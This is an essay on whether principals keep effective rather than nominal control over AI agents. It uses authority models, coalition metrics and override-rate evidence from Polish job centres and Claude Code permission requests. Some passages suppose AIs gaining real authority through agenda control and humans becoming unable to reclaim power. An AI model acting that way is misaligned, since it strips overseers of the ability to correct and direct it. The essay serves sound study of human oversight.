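# Nominal and effective human control when each AI serves a different principal

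## Why might many AIs with different principals not mean many human centres of power?

A person or body has nominal control over a decision when it holds the title, the legal right or the final signature, whether or not that affects the result. It has effective control when the outcome would have been different had it wanted something else. Economists make a related distinction between formal and real authority. In much of ordinary life, the two kinds of control go together. The distinction matters when someone or something else makes the decisions, and in many forecasts of advanced AI, AI systems make a large share of them for firms and governments.

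Those forecasts fall roughly into two kinds. In one, a single AI, or the group behind it, pulls so far ahead that it can dictate to everyone else. In the other, which writers call multipolar, several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The multipolar world looks more like the present, in which firms compete and states balance one another, except that each would have an AI working for it. Power might then stay divided among several groups of humans, as this resemblance suggests, but that conclusion needs an argument. The fact that several AIs answer to different people does not by itself establish that several groups of people shape what happens.

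### Principals, agents and delegation

A principal is the person, firm or state that an AI acts for and answers to. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) define the term in nearly the same way in *MPAC*, a proposed technical standard for AI agents with different owners. They call a setting multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have at least one agent and none has authority over the others' agents. Their examples range from two engineers whose coding agents edit the same files to competing organisations whose agents negotiate a supply-chain allocation. In each case, no single person has the authority to settle a disagreement between the agents. Qian and colleagues also allow an automated system with delegated authority to count as a principal, so a count of principals in their sense is not necessarily a count of humans.

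The legal sense of "principal" is stricter because it includes control over the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary of the common law, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". Here, whether a principal has control must stay an open question, because the definition would otherwise settle it in advance.

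An AI agent makes decisions or takes actions for its principal, rather than only giving advice. Kolt contrasts "copilots", which produce content on request, with "autopilots", which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. He considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves nearly everything open, including which platforms and methods the agent may use, when it should come back for consent, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. If the agent fills those gaps itself, the principal can lose some control without the agent disobeying any instruction.

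Delegation means handing over such decisions. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes it by which parts of a task people hand over, how they check the results, and when they step in to change course or take back control. Two principals can therefore delegate the same task and keep very different amounts of control over it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, calls one principal with one AI single/single and many principals with many AIs multi/multi. Alignment, the degree to which an AI agent's aims match its principal's, is primarily a single/single matter, whereas the inference that many AIs mean many human centres of power concerns the multi/multi case.

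### Two shipping companies and a treaty

Suppose two rival shipping companies, North Line and South Line, carry containers on the same routes. Each has a human board that has put an AI agent in charge of setting freight prices many times a day and negotiating with ports over slots for loading and unloading. When both companies want the same slot, the two AIs deal with each other directly. The boards approve strategy every quarter and sign the large contracts.

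The same arrangement can arise between states. Say two neighbours with a sea border want a treaty that limits naval patrols. Each government has an AI agent negotiate the text, clause by clause, with the other side's agent, and the two heads of government then sign it.

The principals on paper are easy to count in both cases. There are two boards and two governments, and their number does not change when an AI takes over the pricing or the drafting.

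Whether a principal controls its own AI is a separate matter. North Line's board controls its AI if the AI obeys an instruction to keep serving a small island port at a loss, and if the board can find out afterwards what the AI did and replace it when dissatisfied. South Line's board might have the same legal rights but be unable to do any of this, because nobody there understands the system or could run the company for a week without it.

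A principal can control its AI and still have little influence over the outcome. Freight rates on the route depend on what both AIs charge, and the port timetable depends on what both AIs and the port accept. Suppose North Line's board wants slots early in the week for its fruit importers, and its AI presses for them as instructed. If the bargaining would have produced the same timetable had the board wanted weekend slots, the board has complete control of its AI but hardly any control over the timetable. In the treaty case, a government's agent may follow every instruction, yet the text might have been the same under different instructions.

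Some lack of influence over outcomes is ordinary. A wheat farmer runs her own farm but has no say over the price of wheat. In an ordinary rivalry, the influence one side loses often goes to the other, so power stays in human hands. The inference from many principals to many human centres of power would fail if both AIs were obedient but neither board's wishes made much difference, because there would then be no human centre of power at all. A fair test compares the boards' influence with what they could have achieved through human staff.

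The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a small example of how running a system differs from choosing its results. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* attributes the crash to automated trading systems that competing parties were using against one another. Each party could have fully controlled its own system and still had little say over what the systems did together.

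The number of principals can also overstate the number of human centres of power. If both shipping lines rent their agents from the same developer, much of the judgement on both sides comes from that developer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and a few models will probably dominate at first, so decisions that millions of people used to make might in effect be made by a few. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) asks whether separate centres of decision would even persist. It argues that among humans, an organisation's size changes the incentives of the people entrusted with authority, who may exploit those who delegated to them, while very small groups lose the economies of producing together. These pressures help to sustain many centres. It is unsettled whether they would still operate once AI agents are the ones joining and leaving organisations. Even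 if they did, AIs might make the decisions in the surviving centres, with humans in charge only in name.

### Shareholders and monarchs

People have owned things without controlling them before. By the late 1920s, shares in the largest American companies were spread among tens or hundreds of thousands of owners. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) examined who actually controlled these companies. He distinguished ownership (an interest in the firm) and management (the conduct of its business) from control, which he said lay with whoever had the actual power to choose the board of directors. His sample was the 200 largest railways, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the sample's combined wealth. Groups that owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies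 and 6% of the wealth. Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the finding famous in a 1932 book.

This could happen without any shareholder losing a legal right. The largest holder of Pennsylvania Railroad stock had 0.34% of it. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign a form passing the vote to a committee that management had picked. The shareholder was left to play what Means called "the part of the rubber stamp", and managers could practically choose their own successors.

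Shareholders could still revive their old powers. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana and had been in substantial control for years. When he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him access to the company's machinery for collecting votes. Rockefeller canvassed the shareholders at considerable expense. Four days before the election in March 1929, both sides were claiming a majority, but Rockefeller won with 59% of all outstanding votes. Until the fight, an outsider would have had trouble saying how much of the control was Rockefeller's and how much was Stewart's.

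Later research has qualified the claim. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, point out that only 21 of the companies in the management-controlled group met the bright-line test that no shareholder had 20% or more of the votes. Berle and Means had presumed management control in the doubtful cases, or had traced it through other corporations. A federal inquiry with data for 1938 found no centre of control in just 31% of the 200 largest companies. The economist R. A. Gordon reworked those data and judged that small, compact groups of owners exercised control through their shareholdings in probably less than a third of the companies he thought belonged in the sample. Cheffins and Bank conclude that American companies never saw a wholesale separation of ownership and control, though the idea of separation remains a valid starting point. Their survey also shows how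 hard control is to locate, since researchers with shareholding records disagreed about the same companies.

The corporate case carries over to AI only in part. Shareholders lost control largely because they were many and scattered, and a board that directs one AI agent does not have that problem. If the board loses control, it must be for another reason, such as the agent's speed or the board's dependence on it. On the other hand, power in the companies Means described passed to other people, and pay, monitoring and lawsuits could restrain them to some extent. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work as well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

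The British monarchy is an older case. In *The Cabinet*, a chapter of his 1860s study of the English constitution, Walter Bagehot divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which win the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. The Queen headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient one. A century earlier the Crown still really chose its ministers, though it no longer chose policy. By Bagehot's time the legislature usually chose the Prime Minister, and ministers were the Queen's servants only in name. The outward forms had stayed much the same, and people still described the constitution in words that had once been true.

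Bagehot thought the dignified parts of government were useful because they gave it its force: "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." The head of government who signs the patrol treaty could end up in a similar role, nominal but indispensable. The treaty needs the signature, and naval officers may obey it because of who signed it, but that person may have had no say in the terms.

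His account also includes a delegate with power over the body that appointed it. The House of Commons in effect chose the Cabinet, but the Cabinet could have the House dissolved. A dissolution led to an election and a new House, so the Cabinet was appealing from one set of humans to another. The main difference from the AI case is that power passed from the Crown to politicians who depended on an elected assembly, while an AI agent that took over the efficient work of a ministry would not thereby come to depend on any electorate.

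### Does delegation extend power or empty it?

On one view, delegation extends a principal's power, just as a minister who leaves most of her letters to civil servants gets far more done than one with no staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats delegation as routine so long as humans can still change objectives, rules and authority, and places the existential danger in permanently losing that ability. If North Line's board can rewrite its AI's instructions at any time, it has delegated work without giving up power. There is a little evidence that people do keep some control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* reports that higher trust strongly predicted how much people intended to delegate, but that retained control was still common even at high trust. However, the study measured intentions, and participants faced no competitive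 pressure. Optimists can also cite the strategy-stealing argument, which holds that people with loyal AIs can copy whatever an AI without such loyalties would do to gain influence.

The opposing view is that principals who delegate to AIs keep their formal authority but lose their actual power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) begins with companies that give AI agents goals, such as designing the next car model, and constraints, such as obeying the law. As the agents improve, people cede more decisions to them, and firms and governments adopt whichever agents best beat their rivals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that the participants give up control because they would fall behind if they kept it, an idea also central to arguments about gradual disempowerment. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that people lose agency even when AIs do what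 they intend, and asks who would have the standing to accept that loss for everyone else. On this view, North Line's board keeps its right to overrule the AI but can use it less and less often without falling behind. Defenders of delegation can answer that an unused power may still be real, as Rockefeller's turned out to be.

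## How can one tell whether a principal decides or only signs?

The definition of effective control gives a counterfactual test. When North Line's AI negotiates a port contract and the company's board approves it, the test is whether the terms would have moved towards the board's wishes if those wishes had been different. If they would not have, the board only signed the contract.

The approval records that companies keep do not show whether a board decides or only signs. Suppose a board approved all 400 contracts that its AI put forward last year. The AI may have understood the board's wishes and drafted accordingly, or the board may have been unable to follow the drafts and signed whatever arrived. Occasional refusals do not settle the matter either, because a board could reject every twentieth contract and get the same terms back a week later in different words.

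The counterfactual test must let the imagined board act on its new wish as the real board would, with the same time and information, because a wish changes nothing if nobody hears it. The test can also mislead when two principals want the same thing. Suppose either of two shipping lines could cancel a joint sailing, and both wanted to. Changing one board's mind would leave the sailing cancelled, so testing each board alone would suggest that neither had control, although together they decided the matter. With several principals, the test therefore has to vary their wishes together as well as one at a time.

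### Why a principal might sensibly sign whatever she gets

A principal can keep the full right to decide and still have good reason not to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap to differences in information. A boss can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

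"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who hires an agent to look into several possible projects, of which she can carry out at most one. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. With effort, the principal learns what all of them are worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the one he likes best, and she accepts because she expects to gain from it and cannot find a better one herself. If neither is informed, no project is carried out. So the agent really decides with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal always keeps the right to decide.

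Let α be the chance that the agent's choice also suits the principal, so that his choice is worth αB to her on average. Her payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the effort she puts into staying informed. If she raises E slightly, she gains B in the extra cases that she now decides for herself, but she gives up the eαB that she would have got on average by relying on the agent. A little more information is therefore worth B(1 − αe) to her per unit of E, and she stops looking when it costs more than that. The better informed the agent is and the closer his aims are to hers, the less reason she has to stay informed.

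Suppose the principal is North Line's board, the agent is its AI, B is 1 and α is 0.95. The board looks into most matters itself when it has an early AI, but very few once it has a much better, later one.

| | Early AI (E = 0.8, e = 0.5) | Later AI (E = 0.05, e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Board decides | 80% | 5% |
| AI really decides | 10% | 90.25% |
| Nothing happens | 10% | 4.75% |
| Board's payoff before costs | 0.895 | 0.907 |
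| Marginal value of staying informed | 0.525 | 0.0975 |
| Share of AI proposals the board accepts | 96% | 99.75% |

The board does slightly better with the later AI (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.907, against 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.895) and saves effort. But it no longer makes most of the decisions, even though the AI has neither deceived nor disobeyed it.

The acceptance rate hardly reflects this change. The board overrules a proposal only when it is informed and the AI's choice does not suit it, which happens with probability E(1 − α). Acceptance therefore rises from 96% to 99.75% while the board's share of the decisions falls from 80% to 5%. A board that still looked into 80% of matters would accept proposals just as often if its AI's choices suited it 99.7% of the time, so someone who saw only the approvals could not tell the two boards apart.

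The right to overrule also affects the result much less often. Aghion and Tirole point out that keeping the formal right to decide, rather than giving it to the agent, makes a difference only when both the principal and the agent are informed. The two must also disagree, so the right affects the result with probability Ee(1 − α). In the example, this falls from 2% of matters to about 0.24%, though nobody has changed the company's rules.

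The value of staying informed drops by about four-fifths, but that might not be enough to make a board let E fall as low as 0.05. If the effort needed to get a little more information rises in proportion to E, a board that stopped at 0.8 with the early AI would stop at about 0.15 with the later one. For E to fall to 0.05, getting that information would also have to take about three times as much effort.

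Several things could reduce a principal to signing. Aghion and Tirole name overload, where a superior has too many activities to learn about each, and urgency, which leaves her little time to investigate. Company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. Splitting authority among several superiors also strengthens the agent if they must all agree before overruling him. An AI that sets freight prices many times a day would create both overload and urgency. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) used "real machine authority" to describe a related effect, in which a person's judgement gets worse as she has to monitor more situations. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a crucial question for human oversight is how many AI agents one human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

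If South Line is in the same position as North Line and the two boards' attention is independent, both boards decide in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), compared with 64% with the early AIs. Both AIs decide in about 81% of cases. Independence is a strong assumption, because a strike at the port would probably get both boards' attention at once. That would raise the share of cases that both boards decide, though never above 5%. The calculation also leaves out any effect the companies have on each other.

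An uninformed principal can sometimes influence the decision by refusing to sign. Aghion and Tirole note that her signature has no effect in their main model only because any serious project leaves her at least as well off as no project. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, she can refuse to sign until the agent shows that the proposal is not that one. North Line's board, for example, could demand proof that a contract does not breach the terms of the company's loans. The board must be able to verify the proof, so an assurance from the AI would not be enough.

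### From human agents to AI agents

Aghion and Tirole's model does not carry over to AI unchanged. Its agent is a person who benefits privately from the project he proposes, and he searches harder for projects when his boss interferes less. An AI may have no private benefit, and better technology can raise e whatever the board does.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, added AI to the model by changing the roles. The AI searches on the principal's behalf and finds the best project with probability E. The agent is a human employee, such as a truck driver or a hiring manager, who chooses how hard to search. The principal gives the final say to either the AI or the employee. If the AI has it, the employee's findings count only when the AI has found nothing, so he makes less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

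This can hurt the principal enough that she would prefer a less reliable AI. In the simplest version of the model, with α at 0.95, the formulas imply that an AI with the final say leaves the principal worse off than no AI unless it finds the answer about 95% of the time. In this model, authority passes from the employee to an AI that is assumed to share the principal's aims, so the principal does not lose control. But boards get much of their information from employees, so if North Line's pricing analysts stopped checking the AI's work, the board's own E would fall without the board choosing this.

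Another difficulty is that α measures how often the AI's choice suits the board, but not why. The AI may have learned what the board wants, and would propose something else if the board wanted it. Or it may always favour full ships, which happens to suit the board 95% of the time. The payoff is 0.907 either way. But the board passes the counterfactual test in most matters if the AI has learned its wishes, and only in the 5% of matters the board examines if the AI always favours full ships.

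A good track record does not distinguish these two AIs. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continuously adjusts an AI's authority by Bayesian learning, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. If the evidence consisted only of results, such a policy could give more and more authority to the AI that favours full ships, and the board would find out only when it wanted half-empty ones. Ruling this out would take far more trust than a 95% record on freight contracts supports. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), even if the AI shares the principal's payoffs, she should prefer to delegate in every possible decision only if she trusts it totally, meaning that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect the same.

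A better test of which kind of AI a board has is to change the board's wish and see what the AI does. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, did something close to this with language models that advise organisations. Park gave them 20 decisions with two options each, changed the circumstances or priorities, and measured whether the recommendation reversed. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the new context justified it. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so. In a separate ranking task, the training changed whose interests the model put first but did not make it neutral between them.

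Park also calculates how hard a default is to overturn. If a model recommends one option 90% of the time, bringing it to an even split means moving its behaviour by 0.51 units on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The distance is 1.61 from 99% and 2.76 from 99.9%. The vendor's training largely determines how far a customer can move the model by prompting, so the customer may be unable to overturn a strong default.

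Some of this rigidity is desirable, since an AI should not recommend sending out an unsafe ship because the board's priorities have changed. The experiments also used written scenarios and measured what the AIs advised, which a real board could ignore. Park, drawing on Aghion and Tirole, worries that managers will find advice hard to ignore when the AI also supplies the list of options and describes the trade-offs between them. The AI can then acquire real authority even though the managers keep the final sign-off.

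### Control without deciding

A board that leaves 90% of matters to its AI may still control them. Someone has standby control, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has called "virtual" control, when she does not act while things go as she wishes but could and would step in if they did not. A board with standby control passes the counterfactual test, because if it wanted a different outcome it would intervene and get it.

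Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can stop him afterwards at some loss to herself, so she does so only if she would gain more than she loses. Their examples include the impeachment of a president and a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes like the one Rockefeller won at Standard Oil of Indiana.

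The agent is free in small matters because the principal would lose more by stepping in than it would save. If North Line's board loses 4 by reversing a contract and 1 by keeping a bad one, it will let the contract stand. It may let a hundred bad contracts stand unless it adds up the losses. The board may also discover the harm too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that take long series of small actions. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but checking only the overall pattern can miss harms until they have happened.

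To have standby control, a principal must know when things are going wrong and be able and willing to step in. The example of the later AI illustrates the need for knowledge, though it does not settle whether North Line's board meets these requirements. In 4.75% of all matters, the AI proposes something that does not suit the board. If the board looks into a random 5% of matters, it catches only one in twenty of the unsuitable proposals and has very little standby control. But if a reliable alarm sent it exactly those proposals, looking into 5% of matters would be enough to catch them all. The board would then control almost everything its AI did without deciding any more often than before. What prompts a board to look can therefore matter more than how often it looks. It also matters who runs the alarm, since an AI that has misread the board's wishes may not notice a problem to report.

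The principal must also be able to step in. A better alarm would not help South Line's board, which cannot run the company without its AI. Some outcomes can no longer be reversed by the time the principal hears of them. A government that dislikes a clause in the patrol treaty can refuse to sign, but after ratification it needs the neighbour's consent to change the text.

A board's willingness to overrule its AI depends partly on what the board knows. If it cannot tell whether its own plan would do better, it has good reason to leave the AI's plan alone. The uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model accepts the agent's proposal for this reason. The board's willingness can also depend on what rivals are doing while it decides.

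From outside, a board that has standby control but never needs to use it looks the same as a board that could not use it. Observers may therefore need to arrange a test. The board could order its AI to do something unusual without warning, or have its staff set prices by hand for a weekend. If the ships still sail and the orders make a difference, that is some evidence of control. The test is more informative if it includes a case where the board has a lot to lose by intervening, because low-stakes interventions do not show what it would do then.

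Philosophers of technology have faced a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many states agree that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but it is unclear what that means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person may only press a button when a light goes on, without the information or options to do anything else. Or she may be able to intervene but not understand what the system can do.

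They propose two necessary conditions, derived from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Baum and colleagues summarize the framework, tracing also requires that this person understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take responsibility for what it does.

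Tracking is close to the counterfactual test. As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently when the reason changed. It also matters which reasons the system tracks. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, North Line's AI could follow each instruction about tomorrow's slots while neglecting the board's old commitment to the island port.

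Baum and colleagues want principals to set rules, limits and values before the agent acts, and to say when it must stop and ask. Afterwards the principal inspects what happened and revises the terms. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each one herself, there would be little point in having the AI. If it acts on the terms she has set, she can control her correspondence without deciding how to answer most of it.

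This is a good reply to the claim that a principal who no longer decides has lost control. However, the two conditions of meaningful human control are weaker than effective control by a particular principal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count designers' reasons as well as users', so an AI could meet the tracking condition partly by following its vendor's priorities. The outcome could also be traced to an engineer at the vendor. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep some human responsible. But to find out whether two boards are two centres of power, one must ask whose reasons each board's AI tracks.

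Tracking also lacks the safeguard that standby control provides. While the AI tracks the board's wishes, outcomes depend on those wishes even if the board cannot intervene. But if an update made the AI stop tracking them, a board without standby control would lose its influence and might have no way to regain it.

### Counting who can settle a decision

These tests apply to one principal and one decision at a time. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) aims to track changes in human control across many decisions and institutions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and centres on decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can together settle a decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. The paper's three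 metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to the minimal ones.

Suppose that five directors of North Line form a pricing committee and decide by majority. Any three of them are a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions and all of them are entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could change this:

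- Human disenfranchisement means that fewer humans take part. If the committee hands pricing to the AI altogether, one minimal coalition remains, with the AI as its only member.
- AI enfranchisement means that AIs join the group that decides. If AIs take one, two and then three of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but the number of all-human ones falls from ten to four, then one, then none.
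- Agenda control means that an AI shapes which options reach the humans. The committee keeps its five human members and votes as before, but only on the prices that the AI has shortlisted.

The figures for AI enfranchisement show why the composition of coalitions matters as well as their size. With three AIs on the committee, the minimal coalitions still have three members, but the humans can no longer settle anything without an AI's vote. Agenda control is harder to detect with these metrics. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls it practically invisible, because people do not know about options they never see. An analyst who counted coalitions only over the shortlisted prices would conclude that nothing had changed. To detect the AI's control, she would have to ask whether the committee could still set a price that the AI had left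 off the shortlist.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux use the distance from this state to warn how close the loss of human agency is to becoming irreversible. Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not be able to reverse this loss: AIs in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from many institutions at once would be costly.

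A single minimal coalition does not have to include an AI, though. Two governments that must both agree to every clause of a treaty form one by themselves, which is an ordinary arrangement. The end state is alarming when AIs make up the coalition, or when a few people have shut out everyone else. Any conclusion about human control therefore depends on who the coalition's members are.

In the port timetable, the metrics differ depending on whether they count formal or real power. Suppose both shipping lines must sign before a shared timetable takes effect, and leave the port aside. Formally, the only minimal coalition consists of the two human boards, and it stays the same when the later AIs arrive. In the worked example, however, both AIs really decide about 81% of the time. Counting real power would mean including the AIs in the coalition, but only after establishing that the boards were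 just signing. The metrics can be used to organise that finding and track it over the years, but they do not replace the counterfactual test.

Counting a coalition's members also ignores whose wishes they act on. If the two AIs settle the timetable and each responds fully to its own board, the coalition contains no humans, but on the tracking account the boards may still have a good deal of control. By contrast, an all-human coalition may have the power to settle a matter but never use it. The two boards could jointly impose any timetable they liked, but as rivals they might not trust each other enough to agree on one.

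The interview also suggests watching simpler trends, such as how often humans override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate, like a rising acceptance rate, is ambiguous because the AI may have got better at giving the board what it wants, or the board may have stopped checking its recommendations. The time directors spend on each decision helps distinguish the two. If North Line's directors still spend a day on each large contract and overrule the AI less often, the AI has probably improved. If they now spend ten minutes, the low override rate is much weaker evidence that the AI has improved, and the directors may no longer know enough to object.

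## How much do human approvals change in practice?

Few organisations publish how often their staff reject a machine's proposals. The published rates are mostly low, and one of the lowest comes from Poland's job centres. In 2014 the Polish government introduced a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each of which could apply for different kinds of help. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that the system scored each person on 24 pieces of data, some from registration and the rest from an interview. The score was originally meant to advise the clerk, who would make the final decision. In early statistics, clerks overrode it in just under one case in a hundred.

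The score affected how much help unemployed people got. About two thirds went into the second group, which got most of the resources. Around 30% went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease, disability or addiction, and local offices had little to offer them.

Clerks mostly accepted the score because they didn't have time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. Clerks may also have known too little to object. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the selection rules were hidden in an algorithm that unknown experts had established.

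Confidence in the scores probably doesn't explain why clerks left them unchanged. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found the system ineffective and liable to discriminate.

Still, the override rate probably understates how much clerks influenced the results. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer was the ultimate decision-maker in many areas but only one part of a broader assessment in others, and that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. During the interview, clerks had to fit each person's main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 options. Choosing a different option could change the score without being counted as an override.

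Other people had much more power over the system than the clerks. Campaigners went to court to get the scoring rules published, the Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, and in 2018 the court ruled that it breached the constitution. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. So Polish institutions did control the system, though it took them about five years and did not depend on anyone reviewing individual scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the system that produces them.

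Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments that tested for it in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments compared how far participants followed an algorithm's prediction with how far they followed an equivalent one from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the three.

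This somewhat eases the concern that officials defer to machines in particular, but people who follow an algorithm no more than an expert may still follow both too readily. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, cites several studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and explanations did not reliably help. The Dutch experiments also could not reproduce the time pressure and worry about supervisors that clerks faced in a Polish job centre.

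### Good proposals or careless approval?

The obvious defence of a low override rate is that the proposals are good but, as with North Line's board, the rate alone cannot show whether they are. If a share q of proposals is wrong, c is the reviewer's chance of rejecting a wrong one, and f is her chance of rejecting a right one, then her override rate is

qc + (1 − q)f.

Very different offices can have the same rejection rate. Three hypothetical offices each review 1,000 proposals and reject 10. The first has a good AI system and reviewers who catch every error. The second has a worse system and reviewers who catch 13.6% of its errors. In the third, reviewers reject one proposal in a hundred at random.

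| | Careful office | Inattentive office | Random office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 74 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Right proposals rejected | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | 64 | 99 |

To tell the offices apart, an investigator needs cases where she knows the right answer. She could take decisions that an appeal or audit later showed to be wrong and count how many the reviewer had stopped. This takes little effort, but it misses errors that nobody discovered. Or she could plant wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewer approves.

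Both methods estimate c. She also needs f, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. She wants c − f to be large, since it measures how much the reviewer's answer depends on whether the proposal is wrong. In the random office c − f is zero, and removing the reviewers would not make the decisions any worse.

Some industries already plant errors routinely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know. Such tests probably overstate how well people normally do, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

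To test a principal's control, a planted proposal has to be one that most owners would accept but this principal would reject. A dangerous or absurd proposal shows whether anybody is reading, but nearly any owner would want to reject it. To test whether North Line's board has a say, a tester could plant a sound, profitable contract that drops the island port the board has promised to serve. An attentive reviewer who didn't know the board's wishes would approve it.

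### Requests from a coding agent

The 13.6% figure for the inattentive office comes from a real test. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so either careful or careless users could approve this many.

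Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

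Real users might do better, because the testers were working in an artificial environment where a destroyed file would not have been theirs. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low score. The post announces that an automated check will replace manual approval as the default for most individual subscribers and small teams, and a low score makes that change look good. Even so, the set-up would have to be very biased for a score of 13.6% to be consistent with effective review.

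The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that it had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding human approval to the automated check would therefore have changed the outcome for about one in 175 dangerous commands.

Users can still have control when the check takes over. If they do not want dangerous commands to run, a check that stops 89% of them serves their wishes better than their own clicking did. Organisations can add rules about what to block, and the agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which alerts the user that something may be wrong. But the vendor writes the default rules, so a user who never changes them relies on the vendor's judgement of what is dangerous.

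The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans come up less often than commands and determine more of the work, so users have both the time and a reason to read them. Anthropic does not report how much the plans change after a rejection, and some users may only want a detail corrected. Still, the 39% figure is good evidence that people can stay involved in directing an agent while approving nearly all of its individual steps.

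The 97% also leaves out many actions that users are never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (instructions that programs use to control a computer). If people turn off the requests they find pointless, the remaining ones should be more doubtful, yet users still approve almost all of them.

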